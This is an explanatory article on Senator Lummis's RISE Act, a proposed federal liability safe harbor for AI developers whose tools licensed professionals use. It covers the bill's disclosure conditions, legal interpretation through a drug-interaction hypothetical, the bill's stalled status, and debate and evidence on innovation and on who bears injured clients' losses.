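# The RISE Act: Senator Lummis's liability safe harbor for AI developers and its critics

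## What is the RISE Act, and where does it stand?

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, is a U.S. Senate bill that would make artificial intelligence (AI) developers immune from civil suits over errors their product makes when a doctor, lawyer, engineer, financial adviser or other licensed professional uses it to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish how they trained, tested and instructed the product and give professionals a guide to its known limitations.

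Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the bill as S. 2081 on June 12, 2025. Congress has not passed it. Two unrelated measures have similar names. New York's RAISE Act is a state measure on safety protocols at the largest AI companies. The weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer covered both it and Lummis's bill in *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Another federal RISE Act, S. 3589, concerns college students with disabilities. It reached the Senate's calendar in August 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's page on the *Respond, Innovate, Succeed, and Empower Act*, so news of "the RISE Act" moving forward may well be about the student bill.

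### Whom an injured client can sue today

Suppose a physician asks an AI product what dose of a drug to give a patient with failing kidneys. The product gives the dose for healthy kidneys, the physician prescribes it, and the patient ends up in intensive care. This raises a question of civil liability, which is the duty to pay damages or provide another remedy when sued, as distinct from criminal punishment. Under current law, the patient can sue the physician, the developer, or both.

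The claim against the physician is for malpractice, which is negligence (failure to take reasonable care) by a professional. The patient has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care, did less than a competent physician would have done, and thereby caused the injury. These requirements are the same when the physician uses software. A physician who copies a dose off a screen without checking it is in roughly the same legal position as one who misread a textbook. Judges have treated lawyers similarly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The fine was a court sanction, not damages to a client, but the judge held the people who signed the filing responsible for checking it.

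But if a competent physician would also have missed the error, then the patient's physician took reasonable care and owes nothing under malpractice law. The patient can then seek compensation only from the developer.

The patient can also sue the developer for negligence, arguing that the company was careless in designing or testing the product, or in warning about its weaknesses. This claim is hard to win because the patient never dealt with the company, the evidence of carelessness is in the company's own files, and the company can argue that the physician's decision, not its software, caused the harm. Clients of lawyers and financial advisers start with a weaker claim against a developer than patients do, because their losses are usually purely financial. Under the economic loss rule, courts in most states ordinarily do not let people recover such losses from a careless stranger.

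The patient's other option is to sue under product liability law, which covers defective goods. The advantage is that some of these claims fall under strict liability, so the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. For example, a buyer hurt by an exploding bottle has to show only that the bottle was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

A patient can use that route against an AI developer only if software counts as a "product", which American courts have not settled. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a summary that judges often follow, defines a product as tangible personal property. It also includes other things whose distribution and use are similar enough, but excludes services. AI software doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It is intangible, and customers often rent it by subscription like a service, but a company may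 sell the same software to thousands of hospitals, as it would an infusion pump.

A second difficulty is that the patient is harmed by information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court considered the claims of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and remarked in passing that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. The judge let product claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than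 the ideas and expressions in it. That ruling binds no other court, and a wrong dose doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is both a statement, like a sentence in the encyclopedia, and the output of a tool that failed at its task.

These questions fall mostly under state law, so the answers can differ from state to state. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and commerce, called liability for professional use of AI a murky area in which states take different approaches. Lummis's bill would preempt state law, meaning that federal law would override state-law claims against a developer who qualifies, whether the client pleads negligence or strict liability.

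That protection is a safe harbor, which means it applies only to those who meet stated conditions. It would not cover recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, which is a more serious fault than negligence. In the example, a developer that had met the disclosure conditions but carelessly failed to test its product on kidney patients would be immune. A developer that knew of the dosing fault, understood the danger and sold the product anyway probably would not be.

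A loosely similar rule already exists for prescription drugs. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states follow, a drug's maker meets its duty to warn patients by giving an adequate warning to the physician, who knows the patient and makes the decision. The doctrine covers only claims that the maker failed to warn, so a patient can still sue over a contaminated batch. The RISE Act would also rely on an informed professional between the company and the client, but it would give the company much wider immunity.

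### How the bill arose

Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), presented the bill as the first targeted liability reform for professional-grade AI and argued that the patchwork of state rules discourages investment. The announcement said first that professionals would keep their legal duty to verify an AI system's outputs and stand behind their advice. That is a fair account of the result, but the duty comes from existing malpractice law. The bill's operative sections protect developers and impose nothing on doctors or lawyers.

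Daniel Kokotajlo, policy lead at the AI Futures Project, said that the group had advised Lummis's office during the drafting of the RISE Act and tentatively endorsed the result, VentureBeat reported in *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The group is a small nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years. It had already called for similar disclosures in *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay it wrote after xAI's chatbot Grok began volunteering claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The essay urged companies to publish their system prompts (text that a model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually cannot see) and the documents that set out a model's intended values. Under its proposal, companies could redact sensitive passages if they gave their reasons. The bill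 closely matches this proposal, asking for both kinds of document and a written justification for each redaction, but the similarity does not establish who drafted which clause.

The group's concerns are also visible in the bill's findings, the opening statements in which Congress would give its reasons. Most of the seven findings are about professional services and unclear liability, but the second notes that some industry leaders have discussed the possibility of artificial general intelligence and of superintelligence, which it describes as able to "fundamentally reshape" American society. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and superintelligence means AI well beyond them. The seventh finding refers to systems that may affect "the future of human civilization". Transformer flagged the wording, which is notable in a bill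 about malpractice suits. But the wording has no operative effect, and the bill's conditions for immunity don't become stricter as a system becomes more powerful.

### The moratorium fight of June 2025

Lummis introduced the bill during a larger dispute over state AI law. The House of Representatives had passed President Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a clause barring states from regulating AI for ten years. The Independent discussed the two proposals together in *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. Both would use federal power to override state law, but the RISE Act is much narrower. It would displace one class of damages claims, and only for developers who had made the required disclosures. The moratorium would have stopped states from applying their AI rules and would not have replaced those rules with federal ones.

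Senate Republicans reworked the moratorium so that states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband money. A budget package can pass the Senate by simple majority, but its provisions must concern the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on which ones do. Tying the ban to spending made it easier to defend as a budget provision. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that opponents still ranged from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, to Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who said she was not voting for "the development of Skynet", the hostile machine in the *Terminator* films. Lobbyists for Meta, Google and Microsoft were pressing for the ban.

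Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how quickly the moratorium fell. On Sunday, June 29, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then a leading Republican opponent of the moratorium, agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its champion in the Senate. The ban would last five years instead of ten and would spare state rules on child safety and on the use of creators' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the text might not protect those rules after all. Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders, and the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. By late Monday she had abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to strike the moratorium. Cruz gave up and backed the amendment too, and it passed 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted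 against it, so Lummis voted to strike the moratorium.

Transformer interpreted the outcome as a victory more for critics of the technology industry than for people worried about catastrophic AI risk, because Blackburn had been content with the deal as long as she thought it spared child-safety and likeness laws. If that is right, the RISE Act also invites opposition from the same critics because it takes claims away from injured patients, regardless of what its findings contain about superintelligence. The vote did not affect Lummis's own preemption clause, which was in a separate bill, and supporters of federal preemption immediately promised to try again by other means.

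### Status in December 2026

The Senate referred S. 2081 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced. Lummis was a member of the committee and Cruz was its chairman, according to the roster printed with a September 2025 hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), but bill trackers show no progress. In April 2026, the American Institute of Physics page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* showed no cosponsors and no action after introduction. In mid-June, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "Introduced," with Lummis as the only sponsor. The bill was still in committee in July, and the *RISE Act of 2025* page on the tracking site PolicySoup showed no hearings or amendments.

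No companion bill has appeared in the House. LegiPlex's *RISE Act of 2025* listed none in August 2025, and ten months later Steptoe's tracker, which gives both House and Senate numbers when a bill has them, gave only the Senate number. The bill's effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed, so if Congress were to pass the text unchanged, the immunity would apply retroactively to acts and omissions from that day on.

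Congress has continued to work on AI through other proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, a group of senators was debating a "duty of care" for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The main terms reported for these proposals did not include immunity for the makers of professional tools, and a duty of care would,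 if anything, move away from immunity. Rival liability bills would too, including the CLAIM Act, which Trahan put forward in October to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

Congress has nearly run out of time to pass the bill. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to legislate on AI before the November midterm elections essentially gone. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law by then. To revive it, a member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress under a new number, and it would start again in committee.

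That person will not be Lummis, who is retiring from the Senate after one term. Representative Harriet Hageman, also a Republican, won the seat on November 3, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Harriet Hageman wins election to U.S. Senate from Wyoming* (2026). Hageman has sponsored an AI bill in the House, the Preventing AI Censorship Act. Steptoe describes it as creating a right to sue over federal employees who pressure AI providers to limit what their systems produce. The bill does not deal with professional liability.

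## When would a developer be immune from suit?

If S. 2081 became law as written, a developer sued by an injured person could raise immunity as a defense, and a court would decide whether the developer had met the conditions. No official would certify a developer as immune. The conditions are in section 4 of the bill, and much of their meaning comes from the definitions in section 3.

An invented case shows how they work. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a urinary infection. Her physician requests a treatment plan from an AI tool that the clinic licenses from a software company. The tool recommends a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, without mentioning that the drug strengthens warfarin's effect. The physician reads the plan, adjusts the dose for the patient's kidneys and prescribes the antibiotic. The patient has a brain hemorrhage, and her losses come to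 $2 million. The company launched the tool in January 2026, after publishing everything the bill requires. It had tested the tool less carefully than a reasonable company would have, and it did not know that the tool failed to warn about this interaction.

Omissions like this are a realistic worry. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models and clinical AI tools on cases reconstructed from primary care physicians' questions to specialists. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The true rates may be lower, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when a tool had only implied it.

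### Developers and errors

The bill text that Congress published defines a developer as anyone who helps create or modify an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or distributes it under their own name. A single product can therefore have several developers. In the warfarin case, the software company and the laboratory that trained the underlying language model are both developers. The clinic would become one too if it rewrote the tool's instructions for its own staff.

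The laboratory and the software company apparently each have to qualify for immunity separately. Section 4 protects "the developer" that releases the documents, and no provision lets one company rely on another's documents. That could be a problem for the software company, which may never have seen the guidance that the laboratory gave its human raters. A court might accept a link to the laboratory's published documents, or it might require only that the company publish its own instructions. Either reading is possible because the definition of a model specification covers instructions "supplied by a developer" without specifying which developer.

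The bill does not define "artificial intelligence product". It uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in the U.S. Code (2024), which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Both a hospital's software for predicting sepsis and a chatbot would fit. Nothing in the text limits the bill to tools built for professionals, although Senator Cynthia Lummis's office described it as a reform for "professional-grade AI". If a physician used a general-purpose chatbot to treat a patient, the chatbot's developer could fall within the safe harbor.

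The immunity covers only "errors", which the bill defines in two ways. One is an output or omission that is false, misleading or incomplete "in a manner that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". The other is a failure to do something the product expressly or implicitly represents itself as able to do. The missing drug interaction fits both. A leak of the patient's records from the company's servers probably fits neither, so she could still sue over that.

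Under the foreseeability clause, a company might have to argue that its error was foreseeable in order to claim immunity for it. In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person argues that the harm was foreseeable and the company denies it. This reversal would seldom decide a case, because the second half of the definition has no foreseeability test, and selling a tool for planning treatment implies that it will catch dangerous interactions.

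### Use by a professional for a client

The bill defines a learned professional as someone who has specialized training, a license or similar authorization from a federal or state authority, and a duty of care to clients, and who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. A person must meet all of these requirements. If an unlicensed medical assistant had typed the question and the physician had only signed the prescription, the software company would need to persuade a court that the physician was the one using the tool.

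The professional must also be serving a client, meaning a person who engages the professional and relies on their advice in a relationship governed by professional rules. A patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious has arguably neither engaged a doctor nor relied on a doctor's advice.

On the bill's plain wording, the immunity also covers suits by people who were never the professional's clients, because it depends on how the professional was using the product and the text doesn't limit who is suing. Suppose an engineer relies on an AI product to check a bridge design for a county, and the bridge collapses under a passing driver. Under that wording, the developer would be immune from the driver's suit as well as the county's, even though the driver never hired the engineer.

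The requirement of independent judgment is harder to apply because the text doesn't settle whether it describes the kind of person who qualifies or what that person did on a particular occasion. Suppose the physician had clicked "accept" without reading the treatment plan. Under the first reading, that lapse would not matter. Under the second, the physician would fall outside the definition, and the software company would lose its immunity. The words "when using tools" give the second reading some support. But a company can't see whether a physician is paying attention, and it would be odd for a bill meant to give developers certainty to make their immunity depend on that.

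If courts adopted the second reading, they would have many disputes to resolve. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists did look at the images, so a court could find that they had exercised judgment, but badly.

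Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output, while time pressure and mental workload undermine that review. In their own trial, however, the 101 physicians often left out the AI's good recommendations, which they would not have done if they were rubber-stamping its output.

### The three documents

A developer must publish two documents before deploying the product and then maintain them. The model card describes the product's training data sources, evaluation, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the text of the system prompt, any "constitution" or similar guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to human raters whose feedback trains the model.

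The developer must also give professionals "clear and conspicuous" documentation of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses. This documentation does not have to be public, and the phrase "prior to deployment" does not apply to it.

That phrase could exclude many older products from the safe harbor. A company that launched a tool in 2024 and kept its system prompt secret did not publish the specification before deployment, and publishing it now would still come after deployment. The company could argue that its latest release is a new product, but the bill's update rule refers to a "new version" of a product, which suggests that an updated tool is still the same product.

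A developer must write its model card "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers" and consistently with industry standards. If all of its competitors publish thin cards, a thin card may be enough. The bill has no test for identifying peers, and it's unclear what happens when their cards differ in rigor. Read literally, the bill might require every developer to match the best card in its field. A court would more likely compare the card with typical practice, but a developer could not be sure of that when it published.

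A developer may redact only the specification, and only to remove information that would reveal trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety. The bill requires a written justification for each redaction but does not specify who should receive it. It does not allow redactions for privacy or security.

The lack of a privacy exception matters because the specification includes "any other text or images" that the product receives and the end user cannot see. Read literally, this could require the company to publish pages from the warfarin patient's medical chart if her tool pulled them in the background. A court would almost certainly avoid that result by limiting the definition to instructions that developers supply, which it lists first. Even then, a company could withhold a confidential security instruction only by presenting it as a trade secret unrelated to safety.

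No agency would check these documents or approve the redactions. A court would examine them only if a developer relied on them in a lawsuit, possibly years after publication. Publishing is also voluntary under the bill, so a developer could keep its prompts secret and face lawsuits under ordinary state law.

### Carelessness and late updates

Section 4(b) denies immunity for recklessness and willful misconduct, but not for ordinary negligence. Some states also recognize gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care, which the bill does not mention. Gross negligence would therefore seem to be protected unless the facts also showed recklessness. The bill does not define recklessness, so courts would have to decide how to distinguish the two.

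On the facts given so far, the software company is immune. Its testing was careless, but it did not know about the missing interaction and had no particular reason to suspect it. The patient can recover none of her $2 million from the company. The bill does not change her malpractice claim against the physician.

Immunity can also depend on whether the developer keeps its documents up to date. It has 30 days to update them after it deploys a new version or discovers "a new and material failure mode". Under Section 4(c), a developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only if the missed update also "proximately causes a harm occurring after that date", meaning that the harm follows closely enough from the failure for the law to hold the developer responsible. A developer could be six months late and remain immune from suit by a patient whose physician never read its documents, because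 updating them on time would not have prevented the injury. VentureBeat overstated the penalty when it wrote that "the shield disappears" if a developer misses the deadline.

The patient's lawyer could argue that she does not need to prove the late update caused her injury. Section 4(a) requires that a developer "continuously maintains" the card and the specification, and a company that let them go out of date arguably did not do so. In that case, it never met the conditions for immunity. The company would answer that this reading makes the detailed rule in section 4(c) pointless. Courts usually apply a specific provision over a general one, so the company would probably win.

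Section 4(c) also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It requires updates to the model card, the specification and "documentation", all "as described in subsection (a)(1)", but the professionals' guide is in subsection (a)(2). The drafters probably meant to include the guide, since "documentation" would otherwise add nothing. A company that corrected its public card but left the guide out of date could still argue that it had complied.

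The 30-day period for a flaw starts when the developer discovers it, so the period may never start if a company doesn't look for flaws. Deliberately avoiding evidence of a serious danger could amount to recklessness, but failing to search hard enough is ordinary carelessness, which the bill protects.

### Which claims would survive

When a developer is immune, section 4(d) applies that immunity to "any claim arising under State law" over an error in professional use, which probably includes claims under state consumer protection statutes. The grant of immunity in section 4(a) isn't limited to state law, so a developer could argue that it also blocks private claims under federal statutes. The bill doesn't directly address those federal claims.

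Section 4(d) exempts state claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and "conduct outside the scope of professional use" from the immunity. It does not list careless misrepresentation, so the exception for knowing misrepresentation would not cover a company that wrongly reported a test result because an employee had misread a spreadsheet. A patient who sued might argue that the immunity doesn't apply because the false report is the company's own statement and so isn't an "error generated by" the product.

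The bill also leaves open whether a professional who pays a client can recover from the developer. State law often lets a wrongdoer who has paid an injured person seek contribution, a share of the damages, from another wrongdoer. The physician in the warfarin case might want the software company to pay part of any malpractice award. Section 4(a) grants immunity from "civil liability for errors" without limiting it to suits by clients, so its most natural reading would defeat her claim as well. The answer is less clear if the company had promised by contract to cover the clinic's losses. A court might hesitate to release the company from a promise it had freely made, but "any claim arising under State law" is broad enough to include a contract claim.

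The bill mentions professionals' own obligations only in its fifth finding, which refers to their obligation to understand the tools they use. A finding does not create a duty that a client could enforce.

The bill also does not specify which act must fall on or after its effective date of December 1, 2025, when a product takes years to build. The warfarin patient was injured after that date, but the company may have done its careless testing before it. She could argue that the testing is the relevant act, so the immunity does not apply. The company would point to its later decision to launch the tool.

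### The same injury on different facts

**The patient used the tool alone.** Suppose she had some of the antibiotic left over, asked the tool whether she could take it with warfarin, and followed the answer. No professional used the product and no client relationship existed, so the company has no immunity under the bill, even though the product, the error and the published documents are all the same. Her state-law claims can proceed, subject to any obstacles they would have faced without the bill. Immunity would be less clear if she had shown the answer to her physician, who glanced at it and agreed, because the company would then argue that the physician had used the tool to treat a client.

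**Suppose the company had known for 45 days that the tool was omitting warfarin interactions** and had updated nothing by the time the physician prescribed the antibiotic. The company missed its deadline by 15 days, and the harm came after the deadline. The patient still has to show that a timely update would have changed what happened. If the clinic's pharmacist circulated every notice from the company, the patient has a good argument. If nobody at the clinic had opened the guide since buying the tool, the patient probably loses on this point.

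The company might also deny that the flaw was "new". If its original guide had warned that the tool "may omit some drug interactions", it could claim it had already disclosed the problem. The patient would respond that consistently missing a dangerous interaction with a widely used drug is different from an occasional omission.

She could also argue recklessness. A company that knew its tool was hiding a potentially fatal interaction, and kept supplying it to clinics without a warning, may have consciously disregarded a serious risk. The company could still have been reckless if the physician had prescribed the drug on day 20, before the 30-day deadline passed. Much would depend on what its staff understood about the danger and whether they were already working on a fix.

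**The company lied about its testing.** Suppose its model card described a trial on thousands of drug combinations, but the company never ran the trial. The patient can bring a state claim for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. She would ordinarily have to prove that someone relied on the lie. Since she never saw the model card, she might need evidence that the physician or the clinic chose the tool because of it. States differ on whether a person can recover when someone else relied on the lie.

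She would do better if the lie defeated the immunity entirely, because she could then sue for negligence without proving that anyone relied on the false statement. She could argue that an account of an imaginary trial does not describe the product's "evaluation methodology", so the company never published a valid model card. She could also argue that inventing test results is willful misconduct, which section 4(b) excludes from the immunity. The company might reply that the misconduct was in the card, while the injury came from a separate and merely careless failure to test. That would be hard to defend if the people who invented the trial knew that no one had tested the tool for drug interactions.

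## Would the shield help innovation, and who would bear the losses?

Supporters of the RISE Act argue that the threat of lawsuits keeps useful tools away from professionals. A developer can't easily estimate its legal risk when courts have not settled whether software is a product and each state applies its own rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's office argued that developers face this risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Under a single federal rule, a small company could sell a treatment-planning tool nationwide without working out how each state's courts would treat it.

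They also argue that the professional is better placed to prevent the harm. The physician in the warfarin case could read the patient's chart, question her and look up the interaction in a minute. The software company could do none of this for her, and it could not test every combination of drugs, illnesses and phrasing in advance. The lawyer Felix Shipkevich has defended the immunity by arguing that developers cannot control every output. Physicians also usually carry malpractice insurance, so an injured patient would still have someone to sue.

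Another argument is that patients can sue when a bad recommendation injures them, but not when they suffer because a good tool never reached the clinic. Developers may therefore be more cautious than is best for patients as a whole.

### Evidence that liability slows innovation

Lummis's office gave no figures, and there is little public evidence that liability has slowed professional AI tools in particular. Physicians have taken up AI quickly under existing law. In American Medical Association surveys, the share using it at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Immunity might have made that share rise faster, or led companies to build more treatment planners and fewer note-taking tools, but nobody has shown either effect.

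Lawsuits over professional use also seem to be rare. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that there are few real negligence cases involving medical AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the Garcia case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, but that case concerned a teenager's own use of a chatbot, which the RISE Act would not cover. A closer example is the Texas attorney general's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarizes patient records. The company denied the state's allegation that it had exaggerated the software's accuracy. But that was an enforcement action over marketing claims, not a patient's suit for damages.

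The supporters' best evidence comes from medical implants. Around 1990, patients sued over defective jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek. After Vitek went bankrupt, many of them sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. DuPont generally won, but it stopped supplying materials for permanent implants, as did other suppliers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices.

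AI tools have a similar supply chain. The laboratory that trained the model in the warfarin case might earn a few dollars from the clinic's use and still be named in a $2 million suit. It could respond by forbidding medical uses, and every clinical software company that had built on its model would need a different model. DuPont's withdrawal also shows that a supplier may leave a market even if it expects to win in court, because defending lawsuits is expensive.

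However, liability can also create demand for safer products. In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell when states limited the liability of health care providers. One explanation is that providers who face fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries. The RISE Act would leave professionals liable, so they would keep that reason to demand safe tools, but it would remove the developer's own reason to make them safe.

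Uncertainty about liability is a reason to have a clear rule, but it doesn't determine what the rule should be. The *AI LEAD Act*, a rival Senate bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, also cites unpredictable liability in its findings. It is meant to give developers certainty by making them liable for defective products.

### The client's side

Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objects that the RISE Act (S. 2081) puts most of the burden on professionals. His is one scholar's view, and public debate about the bill has been thin. Consumer groups, trial lawyers and medical societies have obvious interests in the bill, but those interests don't establish whether they support or oppose it.

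The objection is serious because a professional can know that a tool sometimes fails without knowing where. The software company had not discovered the missing warfarin interaction, so its guide to known limitations would not have mentioned it. The physician could have caught the omission by checking every part of the plan independently, but then the tool would have saved her little time.

The physician was better placed than the company to protect this patient, but the company could better protect all the others because one correction to the tool would reach every clinic that used it. Current law can hold both of them responsible, which gives each a reason to take care.

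Suppose proper testing for drug interactions would have cost the company $300,000 and prevented one $2 million injury. If the company expected to pay 40% of that loss, or $800,000, testing would save it $500,000. With immunity, skipping the testing would save it $300,000, at least as far as lawsuits are concerned.

Supporters can reply that companies face pressures besides lawsuits. Customers can leave, the Food and Drug Administration regulates some clinical software, and the immunity would not cover recklessness. Clinics that expected to bear more of the losses might also demand better testing from their suppliers. These pressures are real, but a clinic can't demand tests it doesn't know to ask for, and a small practice has little bargaining power.

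Ryan Abbott, a physician and law professor at the University of Surrey, has raised the separate problem that human review can worsen results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave diagnostic cases to 50 physicians. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. GPT-4 did better alone than with physicians, scoring 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group, and models have improved greatly since then.

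Physicians also accept bad advice, as the radiologists who followed false AI ratings did. If they reject good advice and accept bad advice, professional review is a weaker safeguard than the bill's supporters assume. The bill could also discourage companies from removing that review where it does harm, because a company whose tool worked best unsupervised would have immunity only if a professional was using it.

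### Who would pay the $2 million

Suppose the warfarin patient sues and a jury finds both the physician and the software company negligent. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the physician, who should have recognized the interaction, and 40% to the company for poor testing. The physician is fully insured. Today, the patient could collect $1.2 million from the physician's insurer and $0.8 million from the company.

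If the company were immune, either the patient would lose the $0.8 million or the physician's insurer would pay it. The RISE Act doesn't specify which, so that would depend on how each state divides responsibility among several wrongdoers.

Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. The physician's insurer would pay $1.2 million and the patient would lose the other $0.8 million. This assumes that the jury is allowed to assign fault to a company that the patient cannot sue. In a state that does not allow this, the physician would bear all the fault and her insurer would pay the full $2 million.

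Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole award from either wrongdoer. The insurer would again pay $2 million. Today it could seek $0.8 million of that from the company, but the immunity would probably block the claim.

Many states combine these rules. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole award only if it bears more than 50% of the fault. Because the physician bears 60%, the physician's insurer would pay everything. If the jury had divided the fault equally, the insurer would owe $1 million and the patient would lose the other $1 million.

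California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and several liability to losses such as pain and suffering. Suppose a state with that kind of rule let the jury assign fault to the immune company, and $1.5 million of the award was for economic losses. The insurer would pay that amount plus 60% of the remaining $0.5 million, for a total of $1.8 million. The patient would lose $0.2 million. (All of these figures ignore the caps that some states place on malpractice damages.)

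The assumption that the physician is fully insured matters too. Many malpractice policies pay no more than $1 million per claim. If the physician had such a policy, under joint and several liability the patient could today collect $1 million from the insurer and the other $1 million from the company. If the company were immune, she would have to pursue the physician's personal assets for the second $1 million.

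She would be worst off if the physician had done nothing wrong and the company was entirely at fault. She would then recover nothing in any state, because no rule for sharing liability helps when the only party at fault is immune.

These examples assume that the patient would win against the company under current law, which is far from certain. If she had a one-in-four chance of collecting the $0.8 million, the immunity would cost her $0.2 million on average, before legal fees. The company also gains less from immunity if her claim is weak today, but it would still have lower legal costs and protection against a rare, very large verdict. The implant suppliers' behavior suggests that these benefits can matter a great deal.

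Congress could protect developers without leaving patients unpaid. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability and conditional immunity with no-fault compensation, which pays victims without deciding who was to blame. In 1986, Congress restricted suits against childhood vaccine manufacturers and created a compensation program, now funded by a tax on each dose. The RISE Act contains no such program.

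### How jurors judge physicians who use AI

If physicians had to bear more of the losses, they might avoid AI tools, and the bill would then slow the adoption it is meant to encourage. In *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, Iong (2026) likewise warns that making health care providers carry all the liability for fully autonomous systems could discourage hospitals from using them.

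Two experiments tested a related fear, that jurors would punish physicians for following AI advice. The earlier one, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 U.S. adults and analyzed 1,356 of them after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose.

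The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the four combinations. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024. They wanted to see whether American attitudes had changed, and whether the results would hold in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. Their analysis covered 1,202 U.S. adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The average ratings in the two experiments were as follows:

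| AI advice and physician's response | U.S. adults, 2020 | U.S. adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In all four groups, participants viewed physicians who accepted standard advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the newer experiment found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting the advice. Tacconelli and colleagues concluded that malpractice law is not necessarily a barrier to medical AI.

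U.S. adults also rated physicians higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave. In 2023, they rated a physician who gave the standard dose at 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's agreement therefore added 0.42 points for either dose, compared with 1.22 points in 2020.

This weakens one part of the innovation argument, because physicians seem to have less to fear from following AI advice than some legal scholars assumed. It doesn't address whether lawsuits deter developers. It also complicates the idea that professionals act as an independent check. A physician who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong looks less reasonable than one who makes the same choice with the AI's support, so the law may give physicians a reason to defer to the AI.

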